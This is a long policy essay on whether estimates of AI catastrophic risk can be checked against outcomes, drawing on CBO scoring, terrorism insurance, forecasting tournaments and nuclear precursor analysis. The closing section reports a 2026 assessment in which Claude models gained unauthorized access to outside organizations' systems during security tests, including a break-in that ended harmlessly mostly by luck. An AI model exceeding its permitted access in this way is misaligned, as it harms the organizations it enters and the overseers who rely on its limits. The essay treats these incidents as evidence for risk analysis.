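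The House passed the bill on June 29 by 373 votes to 15 (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026*, 2026). It used a fast-track procedure that leaves CBO little time for analysis. CBO can usually determine whether such a bill would affect spending or revenue, but may not have time to estimate by how much (CBO, *Legislation considered under suspension of the Rules of the House of Representatives*, 2026).

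### The Fannie Mae estimate and the 2008 rescue

Unlike terrorism insurance, a 2002 estimate of the risk from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can show how a rare-event estimate holds up when the event happens, although it didn't come from a fiscal council. These two companies buy and guarantee home mortgages. Congress chartered them, and many investors believed the government would cover their debts if they failed, even though their securities had to state that the government didn't guarantee them.

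In 2001 CBO estimated that the companies' special status gave them $10.6 billion in gross subsidies. Some observers took this to mean that taxpayers faced large expected losses from a default. Fannie Mae then commissioned a study of that risk from Joseph Stiglitz, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, and two coauthors. One coauthor, Peter Orszag, later became CBO's director.

A new federal rule required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test, in which interest rates moved by up to six percentage points while mortgage losses across the country matched the worst that any sizable region had suffered. Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, assumed that the regulator would enforce the rule effectively and that the companies would hold the required capital. They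 argued that the companies could then become insolvent only in a shock at least as severe as the stress test, so the probability of insolvency had to be lower than the probability of such a shock.

To estimate that probability, they used historical data to generate three million possible futures. Only 65 of these contained a fall in interest rates as large as the one in the test, and none contained a rise as large. The test's other conditions lowered the probability further, and they used 1 in 500,000 as an upper limit. Even if the government guaranteed $1 trillion of the companies' debt and had to pay all of it after a failure, the expected cost would be less than $2 million. If the analysis was off by a factor of ten, they added, the cost would still be very modest. In a foreword, a Fannie Mae executive quoted their finding that the risk of default was "effectively zero" if the companies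 held enough capital to meet the test.

In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them. The Treasury has since received more than that in dividends, but the study had treated such a rescue as practically impossible.

In its first published results under the rule, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported that Fannie Mae had $26.3 billion in capital against a requirement of $20.2 billion (OFHEO 2002). In July 2008 the regulator still described both companies as adequately capitalized.

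The estimate was weak because it assumed that only a shock like the stress test could ruin the companies. The test combined an extreme change in interest rates with very heavy mortgage losses, but the companies failed because of mortgage losses without any comparable change in interest rates. Stiglitz and his coauthors acknowledged that they had much less data on mortgage losses, so much of their analysis considered interest rates alone. They considered this cautious because leaving out one of the test's conditions makes the full scenario look more likely. It does, but the simulations didn't count other ways the companies could fail.

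Stiglitz and colleagues warned that their method would understate the risk if enforcement was weak. A defender could therefore reply that the estimate assumed effective enforcement, which the regulator failed to provide. This may justify their reasoning, but it is little help to anyone who relied on the $2 million figure, because taxpayers bore the risk that the regulator would do its job badly as well as the risk of a severe shock.

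Because Fannie Mae paid for the study, the study's error isn't direct evidence against fiscal councils. But an independent office could have made the same mistake if it had used the same data and treated the stress test's scenario as the only route to failure. An AI scorer would make a similar mistake if it estimated the probability of one detailed route to catastrophe and presented the result as the probability of catastrophe.

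### Asking insurers about the same attack

Each year since 2017, Treasury has also described a hypothetical attack to insurers and asked what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers must answer, and they must use the same scenario, which makes their answers easier to add up and compare. Treasury specifies the location, the number of deaths and injuries, and the extent of the damage. Each insurer uses its policies in force to estimate its total losses and how much of them it, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government would each pay.

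In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel over data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and at about the same time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Federal Insurance Office reported that the insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion in insured losses, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. The cyberattack accounts for nearly $13 billion of the total, about eight times as much as the property damage and injuries. The previous year's scenario, set in Newark, New Jersey, came to about $1.5 billion.

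*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government run a similar exercise for AI. Officials would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurers would estimate the losses. The paper notes that existing AI war games don't produce systematic estimates of what the disasters would cost. Insurers have the actuaries and computing power to do this, and only the government can make nearly all of them take part. The exercise would also be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

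They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global, and that one disaster could set off others, so the exercise might have to expand until it barely resembled Treasury's. They have two main replies. First, many AI disasters would involve damage that insurers already have to consider, such as the effects of a large cyberattack. Second, people thought in late 2001 that insuring against terrorism was hopeless, yet a market for it now exists. The second reply is less convincing because that market still depends on a government backstop, and Treasury concludes that private insurers still cannot absorb the risk alone.

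The proposal would supply only part of a catastrophic risk estimate. Treasury asks insurers what the attack on Ashburn would cost if it happened, but an expected loss also requires a probability. In the hacking model example, the developer and the scorer disagreed only about the probability, so an insurer's damage estimate wouldn't settle their disagreement.

For the same reason, the exercise probably would not do everything its supporters hope. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. But an insurer that has to price a scenario someone else wrote isn't being asked whether the scenario is plausible. The government would have to ask for probabilities too, or choose its scenarios very carefully.

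Treasury does use probabilities in a separate exercise, running thousands of simulated cyberattacks against a sample of insurance policies. It estimated that one type of ransomware attack could cause losses large enough to allow federal payments about once every 50 to 100 years, if the secretary certified the attack as terrorism. That is closer to what an AI scorer would need, but the frequency comes from a model of attacks and, like CBO's estimate, lacks a historical record to support it.

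### Why terrorism insurance is easier to score than AI risk

CBO's job was easier because the law caps the losses the program covers. Carpenter and colleagues mention a modeled attack on nuclear power plants with losses of more than $240 billion. That attack would cost the program no more than one with $100 billion in losses, because the program covers nothing beyond that. CBO therefore doesn't have to estimate losses above the cap, which would be very hard to estimate and could dominate the average. No law caps the harm from an AI catastrophe. A scorer could estimate just the chance that damage exceeds some threshold, as in the hacking example, but that wouldn't distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one.

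CBO also had a natural unit, dollars, because it was estimating payments under insurance policies. Deaths and injuries entered the total as workers' compensation and other claims, so CBO didn't have to decide how to weigh a death against a ruined building. It could also leave out harm that no policy covered. An AI scorer that counted only insured losses could report a small number for a pandemic that killed many uninsured people.

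Finally, CBO could consult prices set by companies with their own money at stake. An insurer may face ruinous claims if it charges too little for terrorism coverage, or lose customers if it charges too much. State regulators also generally require insurers to base premiums on a widely accepted model of expected losses. The prices CBO consulted came from a real market, in which insurers, excluding those that companies set up to insure themselves, have earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003.

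That market is a weaker test than it sounds. Through many years without a major attack, an insurer that charges too little looks just as successful as one that charges the right amount. About 31 percent of insurers add terrorism coverage to broader policies at no extra charge. The federal backstop gives insurers less reason to estimate the risk of the largest attacks accurately, since the government will pay most of the losses above their deductibles.

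Even so, a scorer of AI risk would have less to draw on. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues that the market can't currently provide liability insurance for extreme harm from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of insurance policy exclusions for AI risks and a shortage of the data on the frequency and severity of losses that insurers need to set prices. It recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. If Congress created one, CBO would have to estimate its cost, which would require a probability of AI catastrophe.

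## Why an estimate of AI catastrophe may never be shown right or wrong

Events might never confirm or contradict a published probability of AI catastrophe, for four reasons that people often conflate. Catastrophes are rare, so most years pass without one whatever the true risk is. Developers replace their models within months, so next year's risk comes from a different system. A high estimate may prompt the precautions that prevent the event. And the worst outcomes would leave nobody to check the estimate. Waiting long enough would in principle solve the problem of rarity, but not the other three.

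### How much ten quiet years prove

In the hacking example, the developer and the scorer disagreed by a factor of ten. Suppose two scorers disagree by as much about the yearly chance of some AI catastrophe, with one estimating 1 percent and the other 0.1 percent. Ten years pass without a catastrophe.

If the true risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99 to the 10th power, or about 90.4 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance is about 99.0 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore about 1.09 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. A legislator who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should, after those ten years, favor the lower one by about 52 to 48.

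The same calculation works for other pairs of estimates:

| Two estimates of the yearly risk | How strongly ten quiet years favor the lower one | Quiet years needed to favor it 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 5.6 to 1 | 17 |
| 10% and 1% | 2.6 to 1 | 31 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1.09 to 1 | 331 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 1.01 to 1 | about 3,300 |

As with terrorism insurance, it takes far fewer years without a catastrophe to test a high estimate of the risk than a low one. A developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year.

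A single catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. It would favor an annual risk of 1 percent over one of 0.1 percent by ten to one, because it is ten times as likely in any given year at the higher risk. That would do much to settle the argument, but too late to help anyone who wanted the estimate to prevent the catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describe the same problem. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Without outcomes, nobody can show that a risk model is valid, yet the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. Jackson and colleagues add that risk assessment only has to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not predict the future perfectly. That is fair, but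 someone choosing between estimates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent still needs a reason to prefer one. They also concede that without agreed standards for validation, the field may produce models of dubious value.

### Proving that software almost never fails

Aviation engineers have struggled with similar arithmetic for decades. Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

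In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing it would take to show that software meets a standard like this. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability and watches it run for a time *t* without failing. If the program fails at a constant rate, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is *t* / (*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. An observer who wants even odds that the program will run for another billion hours without failing must therefore first watch it run that long without failing, or about 114,000 years.

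If we apply the formula to AI, then after five years without a catastrophe, the observer would put the risk of one in the sixth year at one in six, or 17 percent. This isn't a sensible estimate of AI risk, because everyone knows more about AI than this observer does. But the observer would need 999 quiet years to bring the risk for the next year down to 0.1 percent, so anyone who gives a figure that low today must be getting nearly all of their confidence from something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software. In one of their examples, an engineer needs a program to last a million hours but can test it for only a thousand, so the engineer more or less has to believe before the test begins that the program will last that long.

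In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

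Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from one program, measured how much its failure rate fell with each fix, and assumed the trend would continue. On that trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

An AI company might reply, with some justification, that it can run thousands of copies of a model at once, far more cheaply than engineers could test aircraft systems in 1993. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that only rarely has to respond, if each response can be tested in a fraction of a second. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. They also complained that some readers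 thought they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could prove, when the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

But they warned that with more simulated testing, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy. A company can ask a model for help with a cyberattack a million times and count how often it refuses, but it can't run a million trials with real criminal groups and real targets. Mass testing can therefore give a more precise estimate of how often the safeguards fail, but the other factors in the hacking estimate remain about as uncertain as before.

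### Developers replace the model before a record builds up

All of these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. This is a reasonable approximation for finished software that does the same job on every flight. Butler and Finelli noted that if the chance of failure changed over time, engineers would need even more testing.

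The assumption that the risk is constant and the years are independent doesn't hold for AI. The risk changes as developers release more capable models, and the years aren't independent because defenders and other attackers learn from each attack. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models describe a single likely attack against a fixed set of defenses, although both sides change their methods from month to month. They doubt that one such attack can represent the risk over a year, let alone several.

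Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent in the first year and doubles every year as models improve. The chance of getting through the first five years is about 97 percent, compared with 99.5 percent if the risk stayed at 0.1 percent. Five years without a catastrophe therefore favor the constant risk by only 1.03 to 1. They would give almost no warning that a doubling risk will reach 3.2 percent in the sixth year and 51 percent in the tenth.

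Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They think it is especially serious for AI because analysts haven't imagined some possible catastrophes, and nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. In their simplest model, borrowed from insurance, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate. They later extend their framework to risks that emerge or change over time.

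A developer might point out that it has released many models without a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar argument for software companies. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, and the observer has no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For a developer that has released 20 models safely, this leaves a 1 in 22 chance, or 4.5 percent, that the next one causes a catastrophe. Even that estimate depends on the new product being very similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A developer usually releases a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't, and similarity is weakest for these new abilities, even though they are where it matters most.

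A track record belongs to the scorer, not to any one model, so estimates for many models can be tested together. A scorer that estimated the risk of 30 different models a year would have about 330 estimates after 11 years. If it had put each risk at 1 percent, it should have seen about three catastrophes by then. If none had happened, the evidence would favor a risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by about 20 to 1. Scoring many models would make the test much faster if the estimates were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the models would be on the market at the same time, and the same criminals would use them against the same defenses. If one security improvement could make all 30 of a year's estimates too high, those estimates are closer to one test than to 30.

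Budget programs change too, but usually slowly enough that CBO can correct its forecast and use the corrected version on nearly the same program.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting couldn't work because any forecast with enough authority would change how people behaved and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). An AI scorer would hope to change behavior in this way. If it publishes a risk of 10 percent, the developer adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the outcome is consistent with both critics' claim that the scorer exaggerated and defenders' claim that the warning worked.

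In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. It is enough that their response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly. Suppose a model would pose a 10 percent risk if nobody took precautions, and each percentage point in the published estimate prompts precautions that lower the risk by one point. An estimate of 10 percent would cut the risk to zero, and an estimate of zero would leave it at 10 percent, so both would be wrong. But if the scorer published 5 percent, the risk would fall to 5 percent and the estimate would be correct.

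Whether a model is released may depend on whether its published risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a regulator blocks any model with a published risk above 1 percent, and a particular model would carry a 10 percent risk if released. If the scorer publishes a figure above 1 percent, the regulator blocks the model and the risk is zero. If the scorer publishes 1 percent or less, the model is released and the risk is 10 percent. No figure the scorer could publish would be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses this situation, sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. One of its examples is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads the government to impose social distancing, which keeps the cases down.

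Their remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each decision. The scorer could put the risk at 10 percent if the developer releases the model to everyone and 0.5 percent if it releases it only to vetted customers. Both numbers can be correct, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. CBO does something similar when it estimates what a bill would cost if it passed.

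However, only one of the decisions is taken. If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers, nobody finds out what a general release would have done. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual rules for rewarding accurate forecasters generally fail in these situations, even when the forecasts are conditional. For example, a scorer that exaggerated the risk of a general release might get the release blocked, and its exaggerated figure would then never be tested.

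Successful prevention can also mislead the scorer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to the hospital. If staff give those patients extra help and they stay well, retraining the model on these outcomes can make it underestimate the risk for future patients who don't get the help. A scorer of AI risk that relied on data from years of strict safeguards could likewise underestimate the risk of relaxing them.

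The same problem arises with budgets. If the sponsor of the spill bill sees a high preliminary estimate and cuts the refund to 70 percent, nobody will ever observe what an 80 percent refund would have cost. Congress also drops bills because of their scores, so those scores are never tested either. Budget offices have kept their standing anyway, so the fact that a warning can prevent the outcome it predicts is not a critical difference between AI risk scoring and fiscal scoring.

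### When nobody is left to keep the record

If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to compare the outcome with the estimate. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that such disasters also distort the records available to survivors, because people can only find themselves on a planet where none has wiped them out.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Suppose an eruption on that scale had a 50 percent chance of happening over the past million years, and humanity had a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption and would still have people. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took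 9 percent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the disaster, the larger the error, and for events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose people on one of these planets find no eruption in their past and want to know whether the chance of an eruption was 50 percent or 5 percent. If it was 50 percent, 550 of the 1,000 planets still have people, and 500 of those had no eruption. If it was 5 percent, 955 still have people, and 950 of those had no eruption.

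Among planets with people, a past without eruptions is nearly as common in the dangerous case (91 percent) as in the safe one (99.5 percent), so the anthropic shadow reduces this evidence for the safe case to about 1.09 to 1. But people are also more likely to exist in the safe case, by 955 to 550, or about 1.74 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.9, the same result as ignoring the anthropic shadow and dividing 95 percent by 50 percent. The two effects cancel, so the historical record is about as reliable as it looked.

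Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that people could never have observed their own extinction, so their survival shouldn't count as evidence. Thomas answers that on standard accounts of evidence, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. The earlier essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a related objection. It describes a planet where the color of the sky is linked to past catastrophes, and argues that inhabitants who know their historical record learn nothing more about the risk from the color.

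Thomas seems right to count survival as evidence, and the case is even clearer with AI. People alive today can write down both scorers' estimates in advance and, if they are still here in ten years, compare the two in the ordinary way. Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural hazards, and note that deep history usually provides little evidence about dangers that humans create.

So the anthropic shadow probably isn't a good reason to distrust a quiet record on AI. The record is weak evidence because 1.09 is a small number. Extinction causes a simpler problem. Anyone who reads a record will be reading one in which extinction didn't happen, so no record will ever show them that an estimate of extinction was too low.

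### Which AI harms would resolve

Many events that legally count as AI catastrophes would leave plenty of people alive to measure the damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which a single large cyberattack could reach. Two scorers might put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, with or without AI, at 20 percent and 5 percent. Attacks in three of the next ten years would favor the higher figure by about 19 to 1, and 17 years without one would favor the lower figure by about as much. A scorer could therefore build a track record on this question within one career.

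The risk that a particular model adds would be much harder to check. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of such an attack would be 5 percent without the hacking model. The developer thinks the model raises it to 5.1 percent, and the scorer thinks it raises it to 6 percent. An attack would favor the scorer's estimate over the developer's by only 1.18 to 1, unless investigators could find out whether the attackers used the model and whether it made a difference.

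Jackson and colleagues expect this to be difficult for several reasons. Records of past incidents often lack detail about which AI tools were involved, and software vulnerability databases typically don't record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of how much damage an attack did also vary widely between sources. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be harder to find out what attackers could do without it. Researchers may then have to estimate that baseline from experiments in which volunteers attempt a task with or without a model.

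For attacks like these, AI differs from budgets only in degree. People can observe the total but have to infer how much of it one model caused, as with the spill bill.

The difference is larger for a rarer disaster, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that killed millions of people. Survivors could investigate an attack and, in principle, check the estimate against it, but decades without one would be very weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. CBO has about the same problem with terrorism insurance, but that is an exception, and legislators who can't check that score can look at the office's record on the rest of the budget. Disasters like this would be a large part of an AI scorer's work.

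Human extinction would leave no one to check an estimate of its risk. Budget scoring has no equivalent, since even when a government defaults on its debt, its creditors are still there to count their losses. A permanent loss of control over AI would be nearly as bad for scoring, because people might survive to learn that the estimate was too low but be unable to do anything about it.

Years of survival can discredit an estimate of extinction risk that is too high, but not one that is too low. A scorer who put the risk at 50 percent a year would be discredited after five years without extinction, because the chance of surviving that long would have been about 3 percent if the estimate were right. A scorer who put it at 0.01 percent a year when the true risk was 1 percent would probably look right for decades, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

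## What could replace a track record

If a scorer can't check its estimates of AI catastrophic risk against outcomes, it needs another way to show that they are better than guesses. Researchers have suggested scoring forecasters on questions that resolve soon, counting near misses, running experiments on parts of a risk model, and rewarding forecasters who agree with other careful forecasters.

In the hacking example, the developer and the scorer disagreed about how many criminal groups would get past the safeguards and how much the model would help each one. Evidence on either point would narrow their disagreement, even if nobody ever saw a billion-dollar attack.

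### Scoring forecasts that resolve soon

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that some AI company will report a serious security breach this year. Her penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a breach is reported and 0 if not. If she says 70 percent, her penalty is 0.09 if a breach is reported and 0.49 if not, so she expects 0.21. She would expect 0.30 if she said 100 percent and 0.25 if she said 50 percent, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Without the squaring, she would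 do better to exaggerate, because she would expect 0.42 for saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

The rule still works for rare events, but it hardly separates good forecasts from bad ones. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent, a forecast of 1 percent has an expected score only 0.00008 better than a forecast of 0.1 percent, about a five-hundredth of the advantage that 70 percent had over 50 percent. Tournaments therefore mostly rank people on less extreme questions, and anyone who uses the ranking to judge estimates of catastrophe has to assume that skill on those questions carries over to rare events.

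Forecasting seems to be a skill. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament on geopolitical and economic questions from 2011 to 2015. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers, picked out the top 2 percent as "superforecasters", and won easily by putting them in teams. Expertise mattered less than habits such as treating beliefs as hypotheses.

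It is less clear how superforecasters compare with experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, rejects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. It found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that experts write the questions in forecasting tournaments to be unambiguous and measurable, which makes them very different from most problems that decision makers face.

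The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect this skill with catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally argued in mixed groups before forecasting again.

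The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments.

Estimates of tiny probabilities can also depend on how someone asks for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, but if it did affect them, nobody will be able to use outcomes to correct the error.

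By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
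| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither group beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

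Judging a catastrophe scorer this way is worrying, because one that always put the risk at zero would do well for the same reason the no-change formula did.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-run risks. Skill may still matter for judging long-run risk, since 38 questions are a rough measure of anyone's skill. But the results so far don't help a legislator decide whether to believe 1 percent or 6 percent.

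The experts underestimated AI progress less badly than the superforecasters did. That might be a reason to trust them more about AI, but they may simply tend to expect any technology to advance quickly. They also expected more progress than superforecasters did in clean technology, where there was less than either group expected. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

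*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and keeping a running record of who is accurate. These tournaments are getting cheaper to run because AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. But the 2026 paper treats whether accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones as an open problem.

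One approach to that step is to ask people in advance which near-term events would change their minds. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views the most. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics at 0.12 percent.

A scorer could do the same with its own estimates. Suppose it puts the risk of some catastrophe at 1 percent, and sees a 10 percent chance that an AI system will evade its developer's control for a month before 2030. It might say this event would raise its estimate to 5 percent. To be consistent, it must then lower the estimate to about 0.56 percent if the event doesn't happen. Publishing these figures would stop the scorer from explaining away whatever occurred, but the 5 percent would still be an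 untested judgment.

### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has converted near misses into probabilities for more than four decades. In 1978, a committee that reviewed the government's main study of reactor risk recommended making more use of operating experience, including precursors. Precursors are lesser events that share part of the causal path to a catastrophe. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident.

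The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain events, such as an unplanned shutdown or the failure of safety equipment. Reviewers discard about 85 percent of the reports as minor. For the rest, analysts estimate how likely the event was to damage the reactor core, usually with a computer model of that plant. They set the probability of failure to 1 for whatever failed in the event and leave it at its usual value for everything else.

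For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators. (The numbers are invented.) Each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and if both fail, the operators have a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring cooling in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 500,000. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance is 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000, which is 100 times as high, even though neither event damaged the core.

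The method also works when the power never goes out. Suppose the generator was broken for three months before anyone noticed, and there was a 1 percent chance of losing outside power during that time. The fault added about 1 percent of 1 in 5,000, or 2 in a million, to the chance of core damage. The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if it added at least 1 in a million. It classifies a precursor at 1 in 1,000 or above as significant and reports it to Congress. In 2002 the NRC identified a significant precursor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had several problems at once.

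The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, nine of which came from that year's 165 event reports. In one precursor, a Texas reactor lost its outside power and shut down automatically, and its backup generators started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

It found 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Counting precursors would therefore be a poor way to measure the danger.

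These probabilities still come from a model, and they will be too low if the model omits a way for a core to melt. But the events test parts of the model, because they show how often power fails and how often generators don't start. The NRC uses what it learns to correct the plant models. Enough precursors also occur in a decade to reveal trends.

According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program has mainly estimated the risk from all operating plants together because a single plant has too few events. An AI version would probably have the same limitation. It could help estimate the risk from the whole industry, but it would be less useful for estimating the marginal risk of one model.

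### Whether the 2026 AI incidents could serve as precursors

For the hacking model, near misses could settle part of the disagreement. Suppose investigators identified the 50 criminal groups and found that 18 had got help from the model, although none had managed a major attack. The developer would have expected five and the scorer twenty, so the scorer was almost certainly closer. Even if the developer corrected its number of groups, the scorer's estimate would still be two and a half times the developer's, because they would still disagree about how much the help mattered.

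Finding this out would require usage data that the developer holds and systematic records, which barely exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents of AI misbehavior and investigate the most serious.

The incidents of 2026 bear more directly on another danger, that AI systems will escape human control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

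A precursor analysis would start with how often this happens, but even that is hard to state. Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only four incidents of this severity, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower because most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. A scorer needs to know how often models in ordinary use get such an opportunity, which neither figure measures.

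Anthropic could replay an incident to estimate how much of the outcome was luck, which the NRC can't do with a reactor. One of Anthropic's research models had broken into an outside system, then stopped when it recognized that the target was real. Researchers restarted the model from that point many times, and it stopped in only about 5.5 percent of the runs, so the harmless ending had been mostly luck.

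Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world rates, because its testing software is designed to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often the same conditions arise in actual use.

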